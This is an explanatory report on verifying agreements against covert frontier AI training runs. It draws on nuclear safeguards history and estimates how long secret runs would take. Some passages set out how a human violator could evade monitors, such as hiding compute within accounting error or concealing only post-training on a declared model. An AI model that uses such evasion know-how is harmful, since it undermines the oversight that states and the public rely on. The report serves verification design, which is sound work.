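# Timely Detection of a Covert AI Training Run: How Late Can Discovery Be and Still Matter?

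## What is a covert training run, and when is its detection timely?

A covert training run is one in which a developer trains an AI model in breach of an agreement or pledge and hides the training from those entitled to check it. Detection is timely if it leaves someone enough time to stop the violation or deny the violator its benefit. The time needed depends on how developers make these models and when a model becomes valuable to its owner.

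### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. To train it, the developer feeds data through the network, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. No single chip can hold a large network, so training runs on many specialized chips with fast links between them, each holding some of the weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring such chips, described runs that used hundreds or thousands of them for weeks or months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, put frontier development in early 2025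 at close to hundreds of thousands of chips.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Many proposed rules measure models by it because it roughly indicates what a model will be able to do. It is approximately the number of chips times their speed times the length of the run, so a developer with fewer chips can reach the same total by training for longer. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, gave about $10^{25}$ FLOP for the most powerful models of that year. An Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip, does roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second on Shavit's figures. At full speed, a thousand H100s would need about 116 days to train such a model, and ten thousand would need about 12. Real runs take longer because chips don't reach full speed in practice.

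During the run, the developer regularly saves the weights to storage. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is a model that someone could already run, though it is weaker than the final one. After the first large run on general data, the developer does post-training, which is further training that makes the raw model useful. One method is reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers or completed tasks. Inference means running the trained model to do work. Much inference serves customers, but a developer can also use a model only internally, for its own research or operations, and this leaves no public trace.

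### What a promise covers

Rivals could make promises about any of these steps. An article in War on the Rocks, a strategy and defense outlet, uses as its test case an agreement in which the United States and China each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and conduct no such run undeclared. Both could keep developing AI as long as they gave this warning. Baker and colleagues also consider halts, in which a party agrees not to develop a model further, or not to deploy it at large scale, while the model would pose unmanageable security risks. A party could break a promise not to deploy without training anything, by putting an existing model into large-scale use. Wasil and colleagues cover unauthorized training runs and data centers, and leave unauthorized deployment to future work.

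Companies can make such promises too, to one another or to the public. Shavit mentions reports on large training runs as a confidence-building measure between competitors, but almost all of the verification literature is about governments checking companies or one another. The main difference is access. A government can demand a company's records and fine it, but two rival companies have no such power over each other unless they agree on an outside auditor. States can also put far more resources into hiding a run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes violators that spend billions of dollars on AI projects and possibly billions more on defeating the checks. The question of timing is the same for companies and states, though a company probably has fewer ways to gain time.

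### Why it is hard to check

The verifier has to establish that nobody conducted a forbidden run anywhere. Shavit would do this by accounting for everything the chips did, leaving no room for anything else. Baker and colleagues divide the task into confirming that declared uses of large-scale compute are what the owner claims and comply with the rules, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared uses could take place in a known data center or on undeclared compute, meaning chips or data centers that the verifying side has not been told about. A violator who thinks ahead will target whichever of these checks is weakest. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that an early nuclear inspection system built around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

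Lawful and forbidden training also look alike. Shavit points out that they need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. The War on the Rocks article adds that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs at once, so a monitor who looks closely enough to tell them apart also learns things the owner has good reason to keep secret. Even owners who comply with the rules will therefore resist close inspection, so a refusal is weaker evidence of cheating than it might seem.

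Finally, a training run produces a file. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) stresses that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts can validate independently, and that AI systems offer no equivalent way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. This contrast is weaker for training than for the finished model, since inspectors can count chips and a large cluster draws a great deal of power. But once the weights exist, Shavit warns, their holder can copy them undetectably and run them on far more modest hardware than training required. Shavit had consumer graphics cards in mind, though the very largest models seem to need more than that. Inspectors who find diverted uranium can take it back, but if they seize a data center after the run has ended, they cannot know that they hold the only copy of the weights.

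### The stages of a violation

A violation begins with preparation. The violator acquires chips, a site and electricity, or sets aside part of a data center it already has, and rehearses the run on a small scale. It then trains the model and makes it usable through post-training, testing and installation on the machines that will run it. After that, the violator uses the model, either internally or against others. In the final stage, it has gained a lasting advantage that would survive the loss of the model itself, such as stolen secrets or research results that feed into a stronger successor.

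Real cases may not follow this order. A violator can start using a checkpoint while training continues. A violator that misuses a declared data center may need hardly any preparation, and one that secretly post-trains a lawful model skips the large training run.

The verifier's stages fall on the same timeline as the violator's. Detection is the moment the verifier first has evidence. That evidence may well be ambiguous (an unexplained power load, an insider's report), so the next stage is confirmation. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating steps for it, from requests for clarification up to temporary pauses of suspect clusters and partial penalties. The last stage is response, an action that stops the violation or denies the violator its benefit, and somebody has to decide to take it. Whether detection was timely depends on which stage the violator has reached by the time of the response.

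### The central condition

Detection is timely when detection lag plus response time is shorter than available time:

$$D + R < A$$

Here $D$, the detection lag, is the time from the start of the violation until a verifier has evidence of it. $R$, the response time, runs from that first evidence to effective action, and includes confirming the violation and deciding how to respond. $A$, the available time, runs from the start of the violation until it is too late to deny the violator its benefit.

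Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a mutual pause between two AI powers, arrives at a condition of the same form. Suppose the country that is behind secretly resumes development. The leader stays paused until it has detected this, after a delay $D$, and has restarted its own program, after a further delay $\ell$, or until the agreed pause runs out anyway, after a remaining time $R_{\text{pause}}$. It still has a lead when it restarts only if

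$$\min\{D + \ell,\; R_{\text{pause}}\} < T_{\text{catch}},$$

where $T_{\text{catch}}$ is the time the follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. The paper is a preprint by a single author, with assumed payoffs and illustrative numbers, so its structure is worth more than its values.

In Gan's model, the leader responds to a violation by resuming its work, without acting against the violator, and this counts as a response as long as it preserves the lead. The model also shows how much depends on the end point chosen for $A$. Gan treats the moment of overtaking as the loss of the leader's position, and states that this is an assumption. In the paper's calibration, a follower that advances from the first day of the pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader still reaches the final capability milestone first after restarting on schedule. Such a violation is never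 decisive if only the final milestone matters, however late it is discovered, but the deadline comes much sooner if a few months of superior capability are enough to do something irreversible. $A$ also changes during a pause, because installed compute keeps growing and a secret advance that starts later catches up faster.

The detection lag, for its part, is a matter of chance. Gan lets findings arrive at random, at an average rate of $m$ per month. The verifier has only $A - R$ months in which a finding is still of use, so the probability that one comes in time is

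$$P(D + R < A) = 1 - e^{-m(A - R)}$$

as long as $A$ exceeds $R$. A slow response lowers this probability even if the monitoring stays exactly as good as it was, and once $R$ reaches $A$ no amount of monitoring helps. One can also work on the other side of the inequality. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that verification and enforcement should aim to make a prohibited run take more than a hundred times as long, which would stretch $A$ and give the other side more time to notice.

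### Where the idea comes from

The condition is adapted from nuclear safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. An IAEA history (1983) traces it to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1945 and 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that was meant to give "early, unambiguous and reliable signals" of a move toward atomic warfare. The agency later tied its detection deadlines to the time a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb components.

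Wasil and colleagues cite the same plan when they ask for "early and reliable" warning signs in AI agreements. They define "early" as detection "before a nation achieved any meaningful unauthorized advantage in advanced AI development", and "reliable" as detection that is very likely. The definition sets no number of days and leaves out the response, since they treat enforcement as a separate question. A verifier could therefore meet it too late for governments to respond in time. If evidence arrives a week before the violator gains its advantage and governments take two months to act, detection is early in this sense, but $D + R$ still exceeds $A$.

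The speed of detection also affects whether anyone cheats. Baker argues that where verification is weak, states are less deterred from defecting, have more reason to defect first in case the other side does, and are less likely to be stopped if they try.

### Three clocks

Writers on the subject start counting at different moments, and their figures are not comparable until one knows which.

Counting from preparation gives the longest lag and the most chances to intervene before any model exists. The Arms Control Association's *Defining Noncompliance* supports this view of warning for the nuclear case, arguing that warning must look ahead and draw inferences from known facts. Whether preparation is itself a violation depends on the agreement. If the parties have banned undeclared data centers, as Wasil and colleagues envisage, the violation begins with construction. If they have limited only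 training, an unfinished building is a reason for suspicion but not a violation.

The "detection lag" of a covert run naturally means the time from the start of training to discovery, and Gan likewise counts from the start of the secret advance. Nuclear practice is similar. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that the IAEA counts from the diversion of material and, in the standard case, assumes that the secret workshops are ready by then. AI complicates this because a covert run may not be unlawful from the start. If large runs must be declared in advance, an undeclared one is unlawful from its first step, but under a plain cap on training compute, a run becomes unlawful only when it crosses the cap.

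Shavit measures detection time from the end of the run. Each chip saves occasional snapshots of the weights it holds, and inspectors examine a random sample of chips large enough to catch a forbidden run with 90 percent probability within, for example, 30 days of its end. For a 100-day run, that means detection up to 130 days after the start, when the violator may have had the finished model for up to a month. Snapshots taken before the run exceeds the compute cap don't show a violation, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs that use at least twice the permitted compute. To catch a run before it finishes, inspectors can set the alarm threshold at a fraction of the cap and sample continuously, but this requires more inspections.

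Suppose a violator prepares for twelve months and trains for four, and a verifier finds evidence one month after training ends. The detection lag is seventeen months from the start of preparation, five from the start of training, or one from its end. Suppose also that the violator can no longer be denied the benefit seven months after training starts. Two months then remain for the response, whichever starting point is used, as long as the lag and the available time are both measured from it. Subtracting the one-month lag, measured from the end of training, from the seven months, measured from its start, would wrongly give six.

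## How does the nuclear inspectorate set its detection deadlines, and are they adequate?

The IAEA's detection deadlines range from one month to one year, depending on how quickly a state could use the nuclear material in a bomb. Critics object that some deadlines are longer than a cheater would need to build one, and that even prompt detection would leave governments too little time to act.

### How the agency defines its deadlines

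The legal basis for the deadlines is a model agreement from 1972. As Cochran quotes it, safeguards aim at "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and at deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection". The drafters left "timely" and "significant" undefined. An advisory group of technical experts spent several years quantifying both terms and submitted its figures to the agency in 1977.

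The numbers later went into the agency's Safeguards Glossary. The current edition (IAEA, 2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. For low-enriched uranium, which most power reactors burn, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture.

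Conversion time is the time a state needs to turn a given form of material into the metal components of a bomb. It excludes the time needed to move the material to the workshop and assemble the weapon. The timeliness goal is the target detection time for a category of material. In the 2001 edition, the IAEA used this goal to set how often inspectors visit.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
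|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

These goals apply to abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity in a short time. The agency also sets a probability of detection. In 2001 the IAEA planned its sampling of material to give either a 90 percent or a 20 percent chance of detecting a loss, depending on the case, and usually accepted a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent. The probability matters as much as the deadline, because inspectors who come every month but have only a 20 percent chance of detecting the loss each time will need five visits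 on average to detect it.

The significant quantities and conversion times are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions, but the definition of "detection time" has changed. In 2001 it was the maximum time that may pass between diversion and detection, which limits the detection lag. The IAEA now defines it as an estimate of the time available for detecting a step on the way to a bomb, for example the time from diversion until the end of the path. That is much closer to the available time, $A$. The 2022 edition also has no entry for the timeliness goal. The agency now writes separate plans for individual states, based on the routes by which each could acquire bomb material, and can set targets such as the probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period. For states without such a plan, it relies mainly on its older, uniform criteria, which still measure timeliness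 by conversion time.

### The worst case behind the numbers

The conversion times are short because the IAEA assumes that the state already has all the workshops it needs, has tested its processes (for instance by making dummy parts from a substitute material), and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb.

This assumption is sensible for an inspector who can count plutonium but may not know about a workshop. It is also realistic about speed. Cochran checked the figure for metal against the Hiroshima bomb. He estimated that the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge had not produced enough uranium for the weapon before July 14, 1945, and that transport to Los Alamos took about two days. The last finished parts left by plane on July 26, so Los Alamos must have made them in nine days or less.

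The estimate of one to three months for spent fuel assumes that the state already has a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, and this assumption makes a large difference. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study which found that a crude plant could start work four to six months after construction began and produce its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week later. A 1966 study by Sandia Laboratories put the lead time at about eight months with six technicians. An inspectorate that could be sure no secret plant existed would therefore have several more months, but it would have none of that extra time if it were wrong.

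### Cochran's critique

Thomas Cochran, a physicist with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, accepted the estimate that converting metal takes seven to ten days. He was puzzled that the agency then set a detection goal of one month. The agency itself said in 2001 that, under the worst-case assumption, detection time should roughly match conversion time. Cochran wanted each goal set at the lower end of the conversion range.

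Suppose that inspectors visit every 30 days and that converting diverted metal into weapon parts takes ten days. If the state diverts the metal on a random day, the next visit has a one-in-three chance of coming before the parts are finished. A state that knows the schedule will divert the metal the day after a visit, which reduces the chance to zero. If inspectors instead arrive unannounced at random times, averaging one visit every 30 days, the state can't plan around them, but the chance of a visit within ten days is still only about 28 percent. The calculation assumes that inspectors always notice the loss and that somebody responds instantly.

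Actual inspections are also less frequent than the goals imply. Cochran attributes this to the agency's limited resources and to resistance from member countries.

His most serious objection is that both the conversion time and the one-month goal are far too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from finishing a weapon. In that time, the agency's staff could not even write their report to its Board of Governors and the Board report to the UN Security Council. If he is right, no inspection schedule can satisfy $D + R < A$. Setting the goal at seven days would make it consistent with the conversion time but would still leave too little time to act on a warning.

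Cochran also doubted that inspectors would notice every diversion. Reprocessing plants cannot measure their plutonium exactly, and he put the error at 0.5 to 1 percent of the plutonium that passes through. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about 1 percent of it plutonium, would have an error of 4 to 8 kg a year, or up to one significant quantity. He estimated that a state with a large commercial plant could take that much in about a month without detection, unless somebody informed on it. The agency's significant quantity of 8 kg may also be too high. Cochran's organization estimates that a state of medium technical skill needs about 3 kg of plutonium for a ten-kiloton weapon.

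Cochran concluded that because inspectors could not be fast enough, states without nuclear weapons should not have the capabilities that make the path to a bomb so short: bomb-sized amounts of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, reprocessing plants of pilot scale or larger, and enrichment plants. NPPP (2014), a working paper from a nonproliferation project at the University of Texas, also casts considerable doubt on the agency's ability to detect the removal of a bomb's worth of material in time, even at the relatively few fuel plants that existed then.

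### The replies

Defenders of the system reply that Cochran treats a planning tool as a binding commitment. He himself records that the advisory group described its numbers as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections. Bragin, Carlson and colleagues, from Australia's safeguards office, likewise wrote that nobody had meant the goals to be mechanistic, and that the agency had expected to develop new ones. They also pointed to the expense of interim inspections, which include those made for timeliness and in 1997 cost the agency two and a half times as much as its checks of the full inventory. Money was a constraint a decade earlier too, when Jon Jennekens of the agency's safeguards staff wrote in the IAEA Bulletin of an extended period of zero real growth.

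This reply explains why the goals are what they are, but it doesn't make them adequate, because a provisional number that stays in use for decades affects inspections just as a permanent one would.

Another reply is that a moderate risk of being caught in time may be enough to deter a state from cheating, since it does not know whether inspectors will succeed. The IAEA regards deterrence as essentially impossible to quantify. In 2001 it added that deterrence should be stronger the more a state wishes to proceed undetected, but the 2022 edition omits this condition. The condition matters because a state willing to finish its bomb in the open has little to fear from discovery unless someone can still stop it. The risk of early detection deters a state only if detection leads to something it wants to avoid, so this argument also depends on a credible response.

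Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, found a wide range of views on how to define timeliness, how much of it the agency needed, and whether faster detection was worth more than detecting smaller losses. Many member states were by then putting more weight on assurance that no diversion had taken place than on deterring it. A late inspection is still useful for that purpose, since it can confirm that a state kept its promise last year, but it is much less useful to a neighbor who wants to stop the state from building a bomb.

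Longer deadlines are easiest to justify for states that accept broader inspections. After the discovery of undeclared nuclear activities in some states, the agency adopted an additional protocol in 1997 that gives it wider access to information and sites. If it then concludes that a state has no undeclared material or activities, the 2001 rules allow longer deadlines for that state. This is reasonable because a state without a secret plant must build one before it can use the material, which the Oak Ridge and Sandia estimates suggest adds months. But the agency can count on that extra time only if it is right that no plant exists, and Cochran thought that a state could easily hide a small enrichment plant.

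Outsiders may also find it harder to judge how well the system performs. *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), from the American think tank FDD, says the agency had begun to publish less about whether its inspections met their goals, partly because it was moving away from uniform criteria.

### Timely warning and effective verification

In 1978, Congress adopted a standard that includes time for a response, now in the U.S. Code's *Subsequent arrangements*. It applies when another country wants to reprocess fuel that the United States supplied or helped to produce, or to transfer more than 500 grams of the resulting plutonium to a state without nuclear weapons. The Secretaries of Energy and State must judge that this will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must consider above all whether the United States would receive "timely warning" of a diversion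 "well in advance of the time" at which the state could turn the material into an explosive device.

The warning here goes to a government that can act on it, and the words "well in advance" require a margin. The officials also apply the test before they give permission, so they can refuse an activity if no inspection could provide enough warning, whereas the IAEA has to inspect whatever a state lawfully possesses.

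The American standard is weak because it contains no number and leaves the judgment to officials who may have other reasons to approve. Warning is the foremost factor in that judgment, but not the only one. For plants that were already reprocessing power reactor fuel before the law took effect, the U.S. Code requires only an attempt to ensure comparable conditions. *B-219816* (1988), a legal opinion that Congress's audit office, the GAO, wrote for Senator John Glenn, found the executive branch's reading of the standard legally permissible but advised careful scrutiny of advance approvals for reprocessing in states without nuclear weapons. *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard* (Greenberg, 2019) describes the period from 1978 to 1996 as a systematic dismantling.

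The idea of "effective verification" came from arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, explained the idea to the Senate in 1988, when senators were considering a treaty to eliminate intermediate-range missiles. He said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. Fetter (1998) used nearly the same test in a paper on verifying deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, perhaps down to zero.

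The word "significant" allows a verifier to miss small violations, and how small depends on the circumstances. A few hidden warheads would matter little between two states that have thousands each, but they could be decisive in a world where everyone else has none. Judgments of significance are also political. The preface to a 1985 study by Krass for the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI notes that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable. Someone who opposes an agreement can always demand more certainty than inspectors can provide.

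### How the Iran deal bought a year

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers took a different approach by lengthening the available time. The American government estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months, and wanted this breakout time to be at least a year. The estimate excluded the additional time needed to build the weapon.

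Before the deal, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and was running roughly 10,000. Under the deal, it agreed to enrich with no more than 5,060 of its oldest type for ten years. For fifteen years, it would also enrich uranium to at most 3.67 percent and hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process.

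Cochran's enrichment figures allow a rough reconstruction of how this produced a year. Enrichment effort is measured in separative work units (SWU). Making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5,400 SWU from natural uranium but only about 1,800 from uranium already enriched to 4 percent, because the early stages take most of the work. Outside experts commonly estimate the real output of Iran's old centrifuges at around 0.9 SWU a year each.

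Before the deal, 10,000 centrifuges could do about 9,000 SWU a year, and Iran had plenty of low-enriched uranium to start from, so it would have needed about ten weeks to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Under the deal, 5,060 centrifuges could do about 4,550 SWU a year. The permitted stock contained about 203 kg of uranium, less than a third of what a bomb requires at that level of enrichment, so Iran would have had to enrich natural uranium to make up the rest. All of this would have taken about 4,300 SWU, or a little over eleven months.

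Neither limit would have been enough alone. With 5,060 machines and an unlimited stock of low-enriched uranium, the same arithmetic gives less than five months. With 10,000 machines and the small stock, it gives less than six. The result also depends on how Iran would have run the machines, because it could have saved two to three months by wasting more natural uranium. The estimate counts only the machines and material that inspectors knew about.

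A breakout time of a year gave governments much of the response time that Cochran found missing. Even if inspectors took a month to notice a violation, eleven months would remain for diplomacy, sanctions or force. But that margin depended on Iran keeping to the deal's limits. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By July 2024 the American Secretary of State put the breakout time at one or two weeks, a loss that faster inspections could not have made up.

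### What carries over to AI

The worst-case assumption also applies well to an AI agreement, because monitors may see chips and electricity use but are unlikely to see rehearsals, prepared data or tested code. So they should assume that this preparation is complete and count the available time from the first forbidden step of training.

It also makes sense to set different deadlines for different holdings, as the IAEA does. A developer with a lawful model just below the agreed limit and a large cluster to continue training it is like a state with plutonium metal. A developer that owns chips but has nowhere to install them is much further from a prohibited model. The Iran deal suggests that limiting what a party may hold can give monitors more time when they cannot work any faster.

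Cochran's point about measurement errors also applies to data centers. At one with 100,000 H100s, a 1 percent error in accounting for their use could conceal the work of 1,000 chips, which at full speed is enough for a $10^{25}$ FLOP training run in about four months.

AI training has no agreed equivalent of the significant quantity. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb of a given design needs, though experts still differ over the right figure by a factor of several. Training compute is a weaker guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. A model also has no critical mass below which it fails to work, so any threshold would be a point on a gradual scale. Nitze's test, which is whether a violation confers an important advantage, might suit AI better than a fixed amount. Rivals would still have to agree on which advantages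 are important, and the history of "timely warning" shows how much room for interpretation an undefined standard leaves.

The agency estimates that 8 kg of plutonium is enough for roughly one bomb, so a state that secretly diverts that much must divert more to build another. An AI developer needs only one forbidden training run because it can copy the resulting weights, so monitors who miss that run get no second chance to catch the training. The number of copies the developer can run still depends on the chips it has for inference.

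The nuclear figures also describe a process that a first success does little to speed up. The conversion times did not change in the 21 years between the two glossaries. A covertly trained model, however, might help its owner design better training methods and so develop the next model sooner. The size of this effect is uncertain, but the parties would have to revisit the deadline over time. A lag that was short enough when they signed the agreement might be too long a year later, even if the monitors did everything they had promised.

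## How long does a secret frontier training run take?

A run as large as the largest on public record would take about five and a half months on 100,000 H100 chips. A violator that starts from a finished model and only adds post-training could finish in two or three weeks. Preparation can add as much as two years for a party that must first build a data center, but almost no time for one that already operates a large cluster.

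### The arithmetic

The length of a run, $T$, is the training compute divided by the rate at which the cluster works:

$$T = \frac{C}{N \times s \times u}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of chips, and $s$ is the top speed of one chip in FLOP per second. Utilization, $u$, is the average share of that top speed that the chips reach over the whole run. It is well below 100 percent because chips wait for data from one another and parts of the cluster break down.

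Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI development, puts the largest known training run at about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. It produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. With 100,000 H100s at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second each and a utilization of 35 percent, the same run would take

$$T = \frac{5\times10^{26}}{10^{5} \times 10^{15} \times 0.35} \approx 1.43\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 165\ \text{days}.$$

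With 200,000 chips it would take 83 days, and with 10,000 it would take four and a half years.

Utilization is the least certain of these inputs, but we can check it against published figures. A standard approximation for a language model's training compute is six operations per active weight per token (a short piece of text). DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, reports that this training used 2.788 million chip-hours. Each chip therefore averaged about $3.3\times10^{14}$ FLOP per second, or 33 percent of the speed assumed above. The same calculation gives 29 percent for Apertus, a Swiss model, and 24 percent for Olmo 3.1, an American one.

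Assuming 35 percent utilization is slightly generous to the violator, but a verifier should err in that direction. At 25 percent, the run on 100,000 chips would last 231 days. Shavit more cautiously assumed that a violator could use every chip fully, which would shorten the run to 58 days.

The largest clusters are also well beyond 100,000 H100s. By December 2025, the largest data center could do more than 20 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, according to Epoch AI's index of its findings, *Our latest work*. GPT-4 took about $2.1\times10^{25}$ FLOP, so a run of $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP would take that data center at most 36 days.

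### How long real runs have taken

The table lists training runs whose length is known or can be calculated, newest first. The lengths for Olmo, Apertus and DeepSeek are the chip-hours in *Buy versus Build an LLM* divided by the number of chips. The rest come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 (32B) | 2025 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 56 |
| Apertus-70B | 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 61 |
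| EXAONE 4.0 (32B) | 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 57 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 |
| Mistral Large | 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |

All six runs above $10^{25}$ FLOP took between 89 and 104 days. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, training compute rose about 17-fold while the length of the run fell by five days, so the whole increase must have come from more and faster chips. Three months therefore looks like a commercial choice, and a violator with enough chips could finish sooner. Over a longer period, however, Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

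These run lengths include time lost to interruptions. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites Meta's record of its Llama 3.1 run, in which a cluster of 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If Meta used that many chips throughout, the 89 days in the table imply a utilization of about 30 percent. Much of the repair work is manual, such as unplugging and cleaning optical connectors, so a covert run would need skilled staff on site from beginning to end.

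No public estimates exist for the training compute of 2026's closed frontier models, and the table has no runs from that year. According to Epoch AI, frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. One more year at that rate after Grok 4 would mean a run of $2.5\times10^{27}$ FLOP, which would take roughly 920,000 H100s to finish in 90 days. But the trend doesn't reliably predict the compute of individual models, since GPT-5 took less to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5. The example of $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP could be about right for a current frontier model or several times too small.

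### Does a cheater have reason to keep the run short?

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argues that stretching a run to make up for a lack of chips is wasteful beyond a certain length, because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods and will overtake the earlier one.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and starts training $T$ years before it. The amount of computation grows in proportion to $T$, but the chips and methods are $T$ years out of date by the end. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate $g$, the value of the run is proportional to $T e^{-gT}$, which is highest at $T = 1/g$. Epoch AI now assumes that each year chips do 1.35 times as much per dollar and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Together these give a yearly improvement of about 4.05 times,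 so $g = \ln 4.05$, or about 1.4, and the longest run worth doing is 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty in the trends, it could be anywhere from 6 to 14 months.

Sevilla and his co-authors originally put the limit at 14 to 15 months because they assumed slower progress. *The longest training run* also considered a developer whose budget keeps growing, which lowered the limit to 2.5 months. Epoch has since given this case less weight, reasoning that a developer can probably add newly bought chips during a run.

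*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compared the theory with past runs and found their lengths consistent with every limit except the shortest. The post still rejected the account of how developers choose a run's length, and called two of the theory's assumptions false. Replying to the post, a researcher at Epoch defended the argument as an upper bound but conceded that other considerations also affect the choice.

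Even as an upper bound, this limit only partly applies to a cheater under a pause. If the pause stops chip sales and research as well as training, the cheater has no better chips or methods to wait for, so it loses nothing by starting a long run now. If chips keep improving but methods do not, the same formula gives a limit of 3.3 years. A cheater with a small hidden cluster could then rationally train for years if it expected to stay hidden that long.

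If research on methods remains lawful, however, a cheater with few chips does better to wait. The party with 10,000 H100s would need 4.5 years for the full run today, but after waiting $w$ years it would need only $4.5 \times 3^{-w}$ years of training for the same result. The total time is shortest, at 2.4 years, if it waits about a year and a half and then trains for eleven months. The wait may involve no violation. Monitors who can see only the training would then have eleven months to find it, instead of the four and a half years they would have if the run began at once.

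### Shorter ways to break the promise

Training a model from scratch is the slowest kind of violation. A party that already holds a permitted model can instead continue its training, apply reinforcement learning to it, or use a stronger model to teach it. The next table compares these routes. Only the first compute figure comes from a real run, and the others are illustrations chosen to show how the length of a run scales.

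| Violation | Assumed compute (FLOP) | On 100,000 H100s | On 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run from nothing | 5 × 10²⁶ | 165 days | 4.5 years |
| Continued training of a permitted model | 10²⁶ | 33 days | 11 months |
| Reinforcement learning on a permitted model | 5 × 10²⁵ | 16.5 days | 5.5 months |
| Distillation from a stronger model | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 days | 16.5 days |

Continued training feeds a finished model more data of the same general kind. Smaller developers routinely use it to adapt a model to their own languages. The makers of SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asia, took a Llama model with 70 billion weights and trained it on another 200 billion tokens. The chip-hours listed in *Buy versus Build an LLM* for this and the instruction training that followed come to about 29 days if the project's two small clusters, of 64 and 128 chips, worked one after the other.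 *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a similar project for Indian languages, records about 25,000 chip-hours for the main phase of continued training and about 53,000 for the whole sequence of stages. A thousand chips could do all of it in a little over two days. These models are far from the frontier, and the record leaves out tests, retries and discarded runs, but adapting a model clearly takes far less computation than making one.

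In the Indian project, the reinforcement learning run took only 763 chip-hours. Frontier developers use far more compute for this stage, which has changed what a violator needs to hide. When a better model required a larger first run, a violator had to repeat months of training before gaining anything. GPT-5 is a sign that this has changed. Epoch AI attributes its lower training compute to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. A violator can now declare a lawful first run, even let inspectors watch it, and conceal only the later training that adds the forbidden ability. On the 100,000 chips in the example, that could cut the secret work from 165 days to about 16.

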